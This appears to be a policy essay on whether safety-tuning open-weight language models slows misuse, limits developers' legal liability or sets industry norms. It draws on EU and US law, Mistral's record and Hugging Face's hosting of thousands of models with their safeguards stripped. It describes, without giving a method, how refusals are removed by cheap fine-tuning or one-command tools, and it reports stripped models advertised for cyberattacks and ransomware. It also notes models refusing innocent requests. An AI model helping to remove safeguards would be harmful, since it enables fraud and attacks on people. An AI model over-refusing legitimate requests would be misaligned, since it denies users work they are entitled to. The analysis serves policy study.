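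The effect of a delay also depends on how impulsive the act is. *Self-poisoning with paracetamol in England* reports that most people in earlier interviews had thought about the overdose only very briefly beforehand. A person who sends a cruel request in a moment of anger may be similar, and the moment may pass before they find another model. Someone planning a fraud over several weeks has time to look for one. One person can also copy software for thousands of strangers, which is impossible with a large supply of tablets.

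### Copy protection for music and film

Copying was the whole problem for the record and film companies. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a 2002 paper by Biddle, England and two colleagues at Microsoft, examined whether technical locks could stop people from sharing songs, films and software. They used "darknet" to mean all the ways people passed copies around, from handing discs to friends to using file-sharing programs.

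Their argument assumes that some users will always have a popular work in a form they can copy, that people will copy it if they can and it interests them, and that fast connections link users. They conclude that works will leak despite any lock. The lock on DVDs was a clear example of what they call "break-once, break everywhere", because one group found a way to open it that worked on everyone's discs. The code spread through websites and newsgroups and appeared on T-shirts.

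According to Biddle and colleagues, even a lock that fails everywhere once broken would be highly effective if people shared only within small, isolated groups, because most people would never come across the broken copy. But if everyone who was interested could share instantly, even a sophisticated lock would be worthless. The ease of finding a copy could therefore matter more than the quality of the lock. When courts made the file-sharing service Napster block searches in its central index, people could find fewer works, and the number of users fell.

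The effort of using a copy also mattered. In 2002 file sharing worked very well for songs, but only determined or very price-sensitive people downloaded films, because the files were huge and a rental cost a few dollars. Large models today similarly take more effort to use than small ones. Falling costs eventually removed most of that obstacle for films and could do the same for large models.

Biddle and colleagues advised companies to compete with illegal copies on convenience and low cost, since tighter locks made the legal product less attractive. Similarly, if a model refuses too many innocent requests, legitimate users have a reason to make and recommend stripped copies, which misusers could then find more easily. In the mathematical model, careless safety tuning would both raise the cost $C$ and lower the effort $s$.

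Sharing stripped models differs from sharing music in a few ways. Songs don't go out of date, but a better model appears every few months and somebody has to strip each new one, so a misuser who insists on the latest model may have to wait. In other respects, models are easier to share than music was. Record companies could sue the people who ran the indexes because much of the copying was illegal. DeepSeek released R1 under a license that allows anyone to modify and republish it, so a person who posts a stripped version doesn't need to hide.

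Copy protection is the better precedent for people who look for a copy of the model with the safeguards removed, and the paracetamol rules for people who act on impulse in whatever app they have open. The argument that safety tuning slows misuse rests mostly on the impulsive users, and its strength depends on how many of them there are and how much harm they would do.

### Measuring who gives up

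A host could start by recording whether users stop, reword the request or close their account after a refusal. It would need to separate harmful requests from innocent ones refused by mistake, or it would count a nurse who rewords a question about overdoses as a persistent misuser. Even a careful count would give only an upper limit on the share of misusers who give up, because the host cannot see who switched to another model.

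Researchers could follow people further in an experiment by training a model to refuse a harmless request, such as one for the answer to an invented puzzle, and leaving a copy with the refusal removed somewhere on the internet. They would then pay volunteers to get the answer, count how many found the copy and how many got it running, and time each step. Paid volunteers have different motives from people who mean harm, so the results would be better evidence of how difficult each step is than of how many misusers would take it.

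The other approach is to compare misuse before and after safeguards become easier to remove, for instance when someone releases a tool that removes them with a single command. If misuse rises soon afterwards, the effort of removal had probably been holding people back. If it doesn't, that might mean that few people wanted to misuse the model, or that people could already get copies with the safeguards removed. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by also studying misuse when such copies become harder to find, for example after a large site takes them down.

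The paracetamol studies offer a good template for such a comparison. An early one, *UK legislation on analgesic packs*, tracked painkiller sales, non-fatal overdoses, liver unit admissions and deaths, so it could show at which stage something had changed. The equivalents for AI would be downloads of models with their safeguards removed, abuse reports from hosts and recorded harms. Researchers should also choose the starting date in advance and track a similar kind of harm that language models do little to assist, since both choices caused problems in the paracetamol debate. Outcome data would be the hardest problem, because Hawton and colleagues had quarterly national death records going back to 1993, while nobody keeps a comparable count of harm done with language models.

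## The view that safety tuning limits the developer's liability

A company might train a model to refuse harmful requests only to protect itself from lawsuits. The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert wrote about such training in 2023, in Interconnects' *Undoing RLHF and the brittleness of safe LLMs*, after new papers had shown that a small amount of further training could remove a chat model's refusals. He concluded that building safety into open weights is "a hollow approach protecting only liability rather than malicious use".

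Lambert reasoned that a company that deploys a model should answer for the harmful content it serves. Meta therefore needs refusals in the Llama models that run in its own products and those that cloud providers offer under agreements with Meta. But once somebody else fine-tunes the weights, he wrote, "that liability train should immediately break", because Meta does not endorse the result and someone else has to supply the servers and attract the users. He thought that the removal of safeguards was a bigger problem for OpenAI, whose customers fine-tune and run models on OpenAI's own systems, so responsibility never clearly passes to them. He still thought Meta should release tuned models, though he no longer cared much whether open weights had a safety filter.

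Lambert used "should" to say where responsibility ought to fall, and cited no statute or case. The word "only" is too strong if the same training also protects people who use the unmodified model. There is no sign that Lambert has withdrawn the claim. *6 months to live for open models* (Lambert, 2026) still defends open models, this time against policies that could make them "a permanent second class citizen".

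### Negligence and defective products

A victim who sues a developer will usually argue that the developer was careless, that its product was defective, or both.

Carelessness, or negligence, means a failure to take reasonable care. A court asks what a sensible developer would have done in the same position. Common practice in the industry is good evidence of that, though a court can find a whole industry careless. The American judge Learned Hand proposed a well-known version of the test in 1947: leaving out a precaution is careless if its burden $B$ is smaller than the probability of harm $P$ multiplied by the loss $L$. If a precaution only lowers the probability, by $\Delta P$, the test becomes

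$$B<\Delta P\times L$$

Suppose a release has a 50% chance of leading to $100 million of harm, and ordinary safety tuning reduces the chance to 45%. The tuning prevents $5 million in expected harm, so a developer who could have done it for $2 million was careless to leave it out. Suppose also that tougher training would cost another $10 million but reduce the chance by only one more percentage point, because somebody would remove the safeguards anyway. That would prevent only $1 million in expected harm, so leaving it out was reasonable. A developer can therefore have a legal duty to install a safeguard that stops few people without having a duty to install the strongest one available.

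The victim must also show that the carelessness caused the loss. A deliberate crime by someone else often breaks the chain of causation, but less readily if the conduct was risky because it could lead to that kind of crime.

A defective product claim depends more on the product than on the maker's conduct. A design defect is a fault in the plan, so every copy has it. Many American courts require the victim to identify a reasonable alternative design. This is a practical change that would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and the victim must show that the product was not reasonably safe without it. Under European law, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. Both approaches require makers to allow for some foreseeable misuse, such as a child playing with a machine.

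Makers can often defend themselves by showing that someone substantially modified the product after they sold it. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-molding machine, and a young worker reached through it and injured his hand. Although there was evidence that the maker knew the factory altered its machines this way, New York's highest court ruled for the maker because a manufacturer does not have to design safety features that nobody can defeat. Six years later, in *Lopez v. Precision Papers*, the same court allowed a claim over a forklift with a removable overhead guard because the maker might have intended people to use it without the guard.

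A developer would want a court to compare its model with the molding machine, and a claimant would prefer a comparison with the forklift. Open weights resemble both, because the developer did not intend anyone to remove the refusals but published the weights partly so that people could change them.

It is also unclear whether weights count as a product. American product liability law developed around physical goods, and courts have often declined to apply it to ideas and information. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims proceed against the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI, but only where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it. Character.AI was a finished service that the company ran itself, whereas a file of weights does nothing until someone's software runs it. A court could therefore see the file as a machine part or as published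 information.

### A stripped copy and a fraudster

Suppose a developer releases a safety-tuned model for free. A stranger removes the refusals and posts the modified model. A fraudster downloads it and uses it to write months of affectionate messages to a retired teacher, who sends him $40,000. The fraudster disappears, so the teacher sues the developer.

The developer's lawyers would first argue that the model refused requests of this kind when it was released, and that other leading developers train their models in much the same way. They would then argue that one stranger deliberately removed the refusals and another deliberately committed the fraud. If the teacher argues that the model needed a better design, the lawyers can ask what design would have worked, since Casper and colleagues doubt that developers can yet make refusals hard enough to remove.

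The teacher's lawyers would reply that the developer could have foreseen all of this. In May 2026 the *Financial Times* published tests in which a journalist removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes with no specialist hardware. In an alert about the tests, the law firm Akerman called safety alignment in open-weight models "a removable feature, not a structural property". A claimant could also quote Google, which responded to the tests by describing removal as a known challenge for all open models. The lawyers would argue that the better design was to keep the weights and sell access, with filters and account bans that a fraudster could not switch off. The developer might answer that selling access is a different product, not a different design of the same product.

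The teacher's case is also weaker because the safeguards are easy to remove. If no available training would have stopped the fraudster, the teacher cannot argue that better training would have prevented the loss. The teacher would have to argue that the developer should never have released the weights, which is a much larger claim for a court to accept.

If the developer had released the same model without safety tuning, the fraudster would have used it as shipped. The developer could still blame the fraudster, but it could not argue that someone had modified the model, and it would have to explain why it skipped a precaution its competitors take. Safety tuning therefore does help the defense, mainly because the harm then depends on someone else's deliberate decision to alter the model.

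Safety tuning may not help the developer much here, because the teacher would probably lose the case with or without it. Many courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses to someone who had no dealings with the defendant. The teacher would also have to prove which model wrote the messages, and a copy running on the fraudster's own computer leaves no records with any company. The developer is more exposed to liability when a model contributes to an injury or death and the victim knows which product was involved.

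### The European product liability directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) contains the most detailed rules on these questions. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, and it counts software as a product. It will apply to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Earlier products remain under the 1985 directive, so the new rules will not cover most open-weight models now in circulation unless someone changes one enough to make it a new product.

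The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) is the final text of the same law. Under its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, a company that provides an AI system counts as a manufacturer, but information and "the mere source code of software" do not count as products. The recitals do not mention model weights. A court might treat weights as software, or as a component of the product that somebody builds with them, since the directive allows components to be intangible.

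The teacher would get nothing under this directive. It compensates for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, and the recitals exclude pure economic loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise says that companies selling AI agents under their own brand will have to pay for harm to people but not for lost money. The teacher would need to rely on national negligence law instead. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made such claims easier to prove, but the European Commission withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) talks with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still split in October 2026 over bringing back AI liability rules.

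The directive matters more if the harm is physical. Suppose a small company builds a companion app on the stripped copy, and the app encourages a user to self-harm. The app company is the obvious defendant because it sold the finished product. Several rules determine whether the original developer is also liable.

The first is an exclusion for free and open-source software developed or supplied "outside the course of a commercial ...". It would probably cover a hobbyist who posts a copy of a model with the safeguards removed for free. It is less likely to cover a large company that gives away weights to win customers for its paid services, because supply can be commercial even when it is free. According to the recitals, putting software on an open repository does not in itself count as making it available on the market, but open-source software is software whose source code is openly shared,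 and many open-weight releases don't share theirs. If the exclusion does apply to the developer, the app company is still liable for defects in the model.

The directive's rule on modifiers is close to what Lambert had in mind. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then makes it available counts as its manufacturer. The original developer can escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after release. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) therefore says that those who deploy modified models bear product liability under the directive.

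The definition of a substantial modification makes this less certain. Where product safety law sets no threshold of its own, a modification is substantial only if the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee it. A developer whose assessment says that people will remove the model's safeguards has foreseen that change, so the removal would not count as substantial. Read literally, the definition would reward developers for leaving an obvious risk out of their assessments. A court may well resist that reading, but a claimant could use the wording to argue for it.

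Under the other definition, a modification is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" it. Most open licenses allow anyone to modify the weights. If a court treated such a license as consent, the developer could no longer argue that the defect arose later. Under the recitals, a manufacturer does not consent to someone else's add-on merely by making it technically possible or failing to prohibit it. That helps the developer somewhat, although a license that expressly permits modification does more than fail to prohibit it.

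Other parts of the directive favor the victim. A third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if the product was defective. Warnings do not make a defective product safe. Foreseeable use can include some misuse, although one recital ties it to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", which more plausibly covers misuse by a distressed person than by a fraudster. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, which could include its own tests of how easily people can remove the refusals. If the developer does not comply, the court can presume that the product was defective.

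### Rules written for AI

Laws about AI impose duties on developers directly, and a regulator can enforce them even if no victim sues. They can also affect lawsuits, because under the product liability directive, breaking a mandatory safety requirement can lead a court to presume that a product was defective. Most of these laws contain little about a model's refusals.

| Rule | Position in early December 2026 | Does it credit refusals? | Does it credit robustness to removal? |
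|---|---|---|---|
| EU product liability directive | Covers products marketed from 9 December 2026 | Not by name; a court could consider them | Not by name; a court could consider it |
| EU AI Act | In force for general-purpose models, with fines since August 2026 | Only as one way to reduce systemic risk | Only as part of reducing systemic risk |
| EU Code of Practice | In use; voluntary | Yes, as an example of a safeguard | Yes, as a requirement |
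| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Neither requires nor names them | Neither requires nor names it |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Neither requires nor names them | Neither requires nor names it |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above a certain amount of training computation, its developer must also assess and reduce that risk. According to the European Commission's guidelines (2025), developers of open-source models need not supply the technical documentation or appoint a representative in the EU unless the model poses systemic risk. These provisions therefore do not require developers of smaller open-source models to make them refuse anything.

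Developers of the largest models cannot avoid the stricter duties by training their models to refuse harmful requests. The Commission does not accept that safeguards remove a powerful model's systemic risk, though it counts them as part of reducing it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that enforcement began on 2 August.

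The exemption from appointing a representative could also affect lawsuits. When a manufacturer is outside the EU, the product liability directive lets a victim sue its importer or its representative in the EU. A Chinese developer of a small open-source model may have neither.

The AI Act mostly doesn't cover people who strip a model of its safeguards. Someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original, and stripping a model takes a tiny fraction of that. Gomes calls this a "regulatory blind spot", because the most dangerous changes are among those that need the least computation. Since the threshold is only indicative, the Commission could in principle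 decide that a stripped copy poses a significantly different systemic risk. But its *General FAQ* says that modifiers take on these duties only in exceptional circumstances, and repeats the one-third figure. A company that sells a stripped model could therefore count as its manufacturer under the product liability directive but have no duties as its provider under the AI Act.

The Code of Practice says the most about safety tuning. It is a voluntary set of commitments that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers models with systemic risk. Its examples of safeguards include fine-tuning a model to refuse certain requests, filtering the training data, and not making the weights available for download at first. It also says that safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", names fine-tuning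 attacks as one such pressure, and tells developers to take their release strategy into account. A developer that publishes weights and relies on refusals alone would have trouble meeting that standard.

Following the Code can reduce a fine. The Code could also shape what courts regard as reasonable care, even outside Europe. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the chapter as a minimum standard of practice that may indicate what countries worldwide will expect. If so, the Code would help a developer that had done more than train refusals, and a claimant could use it against a developer that had not. The Code's reach is limited for now. The experts who led the drafting assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the duties for systemic risk.

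The American state laws are about disclosure. *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) concerns "catastrophic risk", a high bar that a model would meet if, for example, it contributed materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Large developers must write, publish and implement a framework for managing such risks and send the state summaries of their assessments, according to CalMatters' digest of the bill. The Attorney General can seek civil penalties (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The law lets developers choose their safeguards, but a company that promises in its framework to test how easily people can remove them would be creating a duty for itself.

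New York's law is similar to California's. The New York State Senate (2026) introduced a bill to amend the RAISE Act in January, and the governor signed the final version in March. From 1 January 2027, according to Davis Polk (2026), large developers must publish and follow a risk framework and report safety incidents. As in California, the main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while California's are capped at $1 million per violation. The amended law also gives the state's financial regulator broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so New York's requirements for safeguards could still become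 more specific.

The teacher's $40,000 would fall far below either state's threshold for a catastrophe. Even in a case that met the threshold, a developer that had failed to publish its framework could not satisfy these laws by pointing to its model's refusals.

### Licenses and acceptable-use policies

Developers can also forbid misuse in writing. Meta released Llama 2 under its own license, with an acceptable-use policy that bans fraud among many other things. A fraudster will ignore such a policy, and the developer can rarely identify who broke it. The policy is useful to the developer mainly as evidence that the fraudster acted without permission. It also gives the developer grounds to ask a website to take down a copy of the model. But banning fraud explicitly also shows that the developer foresaw it.

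These terms bind only the people who accept them, so a disclaimer in the license gives the developer little protection against a claim by someone who did not, such as the teacher. The EU directive goes further and forbids any contract term that limits the manufacturer's liability to an injured person.

The MIT license, which many open-weight developers use, lets anyone use, modify and republish the material for any purpose if they keep the copyright notice. It includes a broad disclaimer of liability but no rules about acceptable use. When a model comes with this license alone, its refusals are the clearest evidence of what the developer did not want people to do with it. But the license permits all modifications, with no exception for removing safeguards, so a claimant in Europe could cite it as proof that the developer consented to their removal.

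A developer worried about this could add a narrow license term that forbids removing safeguards for harmful purposes. Under the Commission's guidelines, an open-source license can include proportionate safety terms and keep the AI Act exemption, but it loses the exemption if it requires very large companies to obtain separate permission, as Meta's Llama licenses do. OpenAI instead released gpt-oss under the permissive Apache license with a separate usage policy. No court has decided whether such terms improve a developer's legal position, but they take little effort to write and would at least make it harder to argue that the developer consented to the removal of safeguards.

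### Looking for a ruling

As of early December 2026, there is no known case of a court, regulator or insurer treating a developer better because it safety-tuned its open weights, or worse because it did not, and no known settlement that required such training. Any of these would directly support the liability argument. Akerman's alert, which advises companies on the legal and practical risks of stripped models, cites no example. The Code of Practice comes closest because it lists refusals as an example of a safeguard, but it does not establish that a particular developer's refusals were good enough.

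This absence is weak evidence that safety tuning has no legal value. Lawsuits take years, many settlements are confidential, and victims seldom learn which model a criminal used. The European directive does not yet apply. Companies also take precautions against claims that never reach a court, so safety tuning could already be affecting lawyers' advice. But a developer that justifies safety tuning on legal grounds is relying on a prediction about what courts will do.

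Better evidence should come from Europe, where the directive requires countries to publish final judgments from their higher courts and the Commission to keep them in a public database. The most useful judgment would decide whether the original developer is still responsible after someone removes a model's refusals, if the developer knew how easy they were to remove. Insurers could provide evidence sooner if they asked developers about safety tuning and based premiums on the answers.

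Researchers could also compare how much safety tuning different developers do. If fear of lawsuits drives it, companies with valuable assets in Europe or America should do more than equally capable developers that courts there can hardly reach. The comparison would need care, because the companies with the most to lose in court often put the same models in their own products and would want those models to behave well even if nobody could sue.

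## The view that safety tuning sets norms

Common practice among developers could matter well beyond court cases. If every major developer trains its models to refuse certain requests, a company that doesn't is expected to explain why, and so is a person who removes the refusals.

Refusing harmful requests would then be a norm rather than just a common habit. People follow a norm partly because they expect others to follow it and to think less of them if they don't. Carrying an umbrella in the rain is only a common habit, because people do it to stay dry. Developers might all train refusals for similarly private reasons.

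The argument that safety tuning sets norms combines three claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

- Refusals tell integrators and users what is acceptable.
- They create an expectation that other developers then follow.
- They give hosting platforms and regulators a line to enforce, because removing a safeguard is a visible, deliberate act.

### Who makes these claims

Developers usually discuss shared standards for safety in general, and say less about refusals. In the framework that Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI, Tse and colleagues come close to the claim about integrators. They say that safeguards added on to a model give downstream developers "a starting point for their own safety systems". They mean external filters, which an integrator must choose to run. Refusals might be a better starting point because they are already on when the integrator downloads the model. Tse and colleagues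 also say that after release "safety training is the only mitigation that continues to apply".

Support for common standards among developers is easier to find. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) wrote the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba and Huawei. The agenda calls managing the misuse of open-weight models "a shared international interest", since weights cross borders and nobody can recall them. It also says that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, so developers need stronger incentives to adopt them. But it does not single out refusals. For open-weight models, Bengio and colleagues are more hopeful about filtering the training data, which they consider the hardest safeguard to remove.

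Tse and colleagues describe the platforms that distribute and run models as the place "where oversight actually happens". They report that TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, wants developers and open-source communities to write shared rules and specify prohibited uses. But they also point out that a developer's restrictions on use often disappear when somebody uploads a modified version of the model.

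### Mistral's change of practice

Mistral is a good test of whether developers follow one another, because it began by doing the opposite of Meta. In September 2023, two months after Llama 2 came out, it released its first model, Mistral 7B, through a file-sharing network, where nobody could withdraw it.

404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot* reports that Paul Röttger, an AI safety researcher, published the Mistral model's answers to 178 questions, which showed that it would readily help with violent and hateful requests. He objected most to Mistral's silence about safety. He said a well-funded company had a responsibility to be open about it, especially when it presented its model as "an alternative to Llama2, where safety was a key design principle". Röttger was holding Mistral to a standard that Meta had set, as would be expected if safety tuning sets norms.

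Criticism led Mistral to disclose the lack of safety tuning, but not to do any. According to 404 Media, Mistral added a notice to the release page only after Röttger's posts, stating that the chat version had no moderation mechanism. In the notice, which is now part of Mistral AI's *Mistral 7B* (2023), the company also says it hopes to work with the community on guardrails for "environments requiring moderated outputs".

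Even Mistral's chat model refused some requests, such as when 404 Media asked about beating a spouse and it suggested a therapist instead. Mistral had trained the model on public datasets, so it may have learned to refuse from examples that other people had written. If so, refusals can spread from one developer to another without anyone deciding to adopt a norm.

The accompanying paper, also called *Mistral 7B*, offered integrators an optional safety instruction to place before the user's message. This instruction lowered the model's score on a test of chat quality from 6.84 to 6.58, while Llama 2's equivalent lowered it to 6.38. Mistral accepted that some products needed moderation but left the choice to integrators.

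Mistral AI kept to that position for some time. dsdanielpark (2023), in *Mixtral8x7B*, reproduces documentation that refers readers who want "safer models" to a tutorial on guardrails. The Decoder's *Mistral 7B gets new version with Function Calling* reports that a later version of Mistral 7B still had no moderation mechanism. *Mistral Moderation API* (2024), the company's announcement of a filtering service for its customers, calls "system level guardrails" critical to protecting the products that people build on models.

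Mistral's latest filter gives the integrator even more control. SiliconANGLE's *Mistral introduces Shieldstral to provide lightweight policy-aware moderation for AI models* (2026) explains that developers write their own policy in plain language and the filter checks content against it. *Shieldstral* (2026) reports that the filter scored 91.3% on a test of how well filters adapt to new policies, compared with 94.1% for a much larger OpenAI filter. Because a filter like this can enforce almost any policy, its release is little evidence of which policy Mistral thinks integrators should have.

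Mistral's models have begun to refuse more harmful requests. *Hannibal Mistral*, a small study posted on the forum LessWrong, tested a range of open-weight models on 30 such requests. A Mistral model from December 2025 with eight billion weights refused 77% of them. Two Mistral models from March and May 2026 refused between 93% and 97%, about the same as models from Meta, Google, Alibaba and Microsoft.

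These figures are rough because the study used only 30 requests, and the older model's refusal rate could be anywhere from 59% to 89% within the margin of error. The newer models also belong to different product lines, so the figures don't compare one model before and after a change. Still, two other small Mistral models from December 2025 had similarly poor results, which makes it less likely that the 77% was due to chance.

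Mistral has not publicly explained the change. Stanford CRFM, a research center that scores developers on openness, examined what the company disclosed about Medium 3, a 2025 model that it offers as a service. Its *Mistral Transparency Report* found no published risk tests and no account of any safety measures in the later stages of training. If Mistral has adopted its competitors' norm of training models to refuse some requests, it has done so without their practice of reporting on it.

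### What other developers say

Other developers of open-weight models also train them to refuse, but the reasons they give have little to do with setting an example. Meta's paper on Llama 2 and OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss focus on how those models behave and what integrators may have to test or add. The framework that Z.ai co-wrote treats safety training as a way to reduce the risk that remains when a developer has given up its other controls. According to Tse and colleagues, DeepSeek's paper on R1 warns that further training can compromise the model's protections.

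Google and Alibaba fit the pattern in how their models behave. In *Hannibal Mistral*, Mistral's newer models matched Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3, among others.

Safety-tuning open-weight models is a common practice among American, Chinese and European developers, though CAISI's comparison of refusal rates shows that some do it better than others. It is harder to establish whether they do it because they expect it of one another.

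### Law, customers and reputation

Legal pressure is one alternative explanation, since Mistral's newer models came out a few months before the EU could start fining developers under the AI Act. The Act may have made Mistral more careful, but it doesn't require developers to train refusals, because they can comply in other ways.

Law better explains why Chinese developers safety-tune their models. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in China have had to prevent content that the government considers a threat to national unity, as well as violent and obscene material. A developer with a chatbot in China needs a model that refuses to produce such content, and publishing that model abroad is easier than training another. The refusals in a Chinese open-weight model are therefore weak evidence that its developer is following an international norm.

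Customer demand could also explain the change at Mistral. In its 2023 notice, the company already mentioned buyers who would need moderated outputs, and it began its 2024 announcement of the filtering service by saying that safety helps make AI useful. A company that sells models to banks has reason to train refusals even if Meta's choices don't influence it.

Concern for reputation is harder to separate from a norm, because people enforce norms through disapproval. Röttger's criticism embarrassed Mistral partly because Llama 2 had shown what a developer could do. Customers' expectations may also come from the norm, if customers want refusals because they are used to models that refuse. The clearest way to distinguish these explanations would be to see how other developers responded if one or two leading ones stopped safety tuning. Those that had only been following the norm would start to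 stop too, while those with their own reasons would continue.

### Hugging Face's line

Hugging Face is the largest test of whether platforms act against models whose safeguards have been removed. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, published in Transformer in November 2026, Stokel-Walker reports that in July the site had more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed.

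Hugging Face's content policy focuses on a model's purpose, banning models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A copy with its refusals removed does not necessarily break that rule, since someone may have removed them for another purpose. The company has preferred to limit its intervention since at least *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), in which it made consent a core value and promised to intervene in disputes "only when necessary". If users flag a model as high risk, Hugging Face can make it less visible, ask the uploader to make it private, require people to request access, or disable it.

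In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a stripped copy of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 whose name indicated that it was for offensive cyber use. The uploader's other models stayed up, including another stripped copy of GLM-5.3 with almost the same name but without the words about offensive use, though people had to accept conditions before downloading it. Stokel-Walker also found models that other uploaders openly advertised for cyberattacks, including one whose makers said they had tested it on writing ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer his questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

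The label seems to have mattered more than the missing refusals, but even labels don't explain which models stayed online. The stakes are fairly high because GLM-5.3 is capable. Stokel-Walker cites Anthropic tests in which it produced working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts and, with its safeguards removed, complied with every harmful request in a separate set.

A platform can ban a model advertised for attacks whether or not developers safety-tune their models. Safety tuning adds a norm only if platforms treat the removal of refusals as a reason to act, and Hugging Face apparently does not. The EU's rules on modified models mostly don't treat it as a reason to act either.

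Platforms could start to use this line. At present they can find stripped copies easily because the makers label them, but a ban would give the makers a reason to stop. A platform could then test each uploaded model with a set of harmful requests and compare its refusals with those of the original, but only if the original had been tuned to refuse. The comparison would also flag models whose refusals an integrator had weakened by accident, so a platform would need other evidence before treating the removal as deliberate.

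Hugging Face has had trouble enforcing even its clearer rules. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found image models for making sexual pictures of celebrities, which the content policy forbids. Many models of real people had moved there from Civitai, another model-sharing site. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai banned them under pressure from payment processors, and that users organised to save copies and upload them to Hugging Face. A ban on one platform can achieve little if another platform doesn't enforce its own. The pressure on Civitai came from companies that could cut off its income, and safety tuning would not have created that pressure.

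Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, made the best case for a stricter approach when he spoke to Stokel-Walker. He said determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but that this is different from offering the modified model to everyone.

### Political refusals

Anyone who proposes to enforce refusals has to specify which ones. DeepSeek's R1 avoids topics that the Chinese government considers sensitive, and the same kind of training teaches models to refuse to help with a bombing. If removing a safeguard is suspect in itself, then removing political censorship is suspect too.

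The American AI search company Perplexity did this openly in 2025 with *R1 1776*, a version of R1 that it trained further "to remove Chinese Communist Party censorship". Perplexity wrote more than 1,000 test questions on sensitive subjects in several languages, and used human reviewers and other models to judge whether the new version evaded them. It also checked that the new version could still reason and do mathematics as well as the original. According to eWeek, the topics the model would now discuss included the Tiananmen Square massacre and the treatment of Uyghurs.

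Perplexity put its name on the model and advertised what it had done. It also had a commercial reason. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* observes that a model that avoids these topics may be less useful outside China. This complicates the idea that removal is a visible breach of a norm, because Perplexity acted openly and deliberately but presented the change as a service to users.

The episode also shows that refusals carry a developer's norms to other people. Users far from China received answers that followed Chinese political rules because those rules were built into the model they had downloaded. Safety tuning will spread bad norms in the same way as good ones.

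People who remove refusals make a broader version of this complaint. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing them, calls the refusals "censorship". In NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, he objects that a "very small set of entities", meaning the large companies behind closed models, decides what is acceptable. In 2023, Mistral similarly called community development of models the surest way to fight censorship and bias. Platforms have also sometimes been inconsistent about politics. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that Hugging Face took down models that imitated the Chinese president's voice but left up similar ones of Joe Biden.

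The complaint is fair for contested subjects, but some refusals have support almost everywhere, most clearly refusals to produce child sexual abuse material. GitHub, the main site for sharing software, bans projects that promote the use of AI to make it, along with terrorist content and sexual images of people without their consent. Hugging Face bans sexual content involving minors. A copy of its policy in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* also requires users, apparently those in Australia, to minimise the risk that an upload could help someone make such material. Mistral committed to testing its models for this risk, though it disclosed almost nothing else about safety in the Stanford CRFM report. The Singapore Consensus says that the science in this area is fairly mature and that the main obstacles are standardisation, adoption and easily removed safeguards.

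People agree much less about hacking. GitHub allows security material that people could use for attack or defense, and says it assumes good intentions. A refusal to write attack code can be a safeguard in one security expert's view but hinder another's work, as Hugging Face's staff found when commercial models would not help them investigate a break-in.

It is hard to show that refusals set norms. Child sexual abuse material, for example, is illegal in most of the world, so developers would have to take it seriously even if no norm existed. A norm would make the most difference on subjects the law doesn't cover, but people often disagree about those.

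### Signs of a norm at work

The most direct sign of such a norm would be developers adopting refusals that no law requires and no customer asks for. Small research models would be a good place to look, because developers seldom sell them. New companies' first releases would be another, since a strong norm should affect them too. Mistral's record suggests the pressure is fairly weak. Its small models were still behind in December 2025, more than two years after Röttger compared its first release with Llama 2.

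Integrators who choose to keep refusals they could easily remove would also be evidence for this view, but many probably keep them without thinking about it. R1 1776, Perplexity's modified version of R1, offers a better test because Perplexity deliberately changed what the model refused. Researchers could give both models the same harmful requests on subjects other than politics. If the two refused equally often, Perplexity would have removed the refusals it objected to and kept the rest. If R1 1776 refused less often, the result would be harder to interpret, because the change could have been accidental. Perplexity's model card reports no such test.

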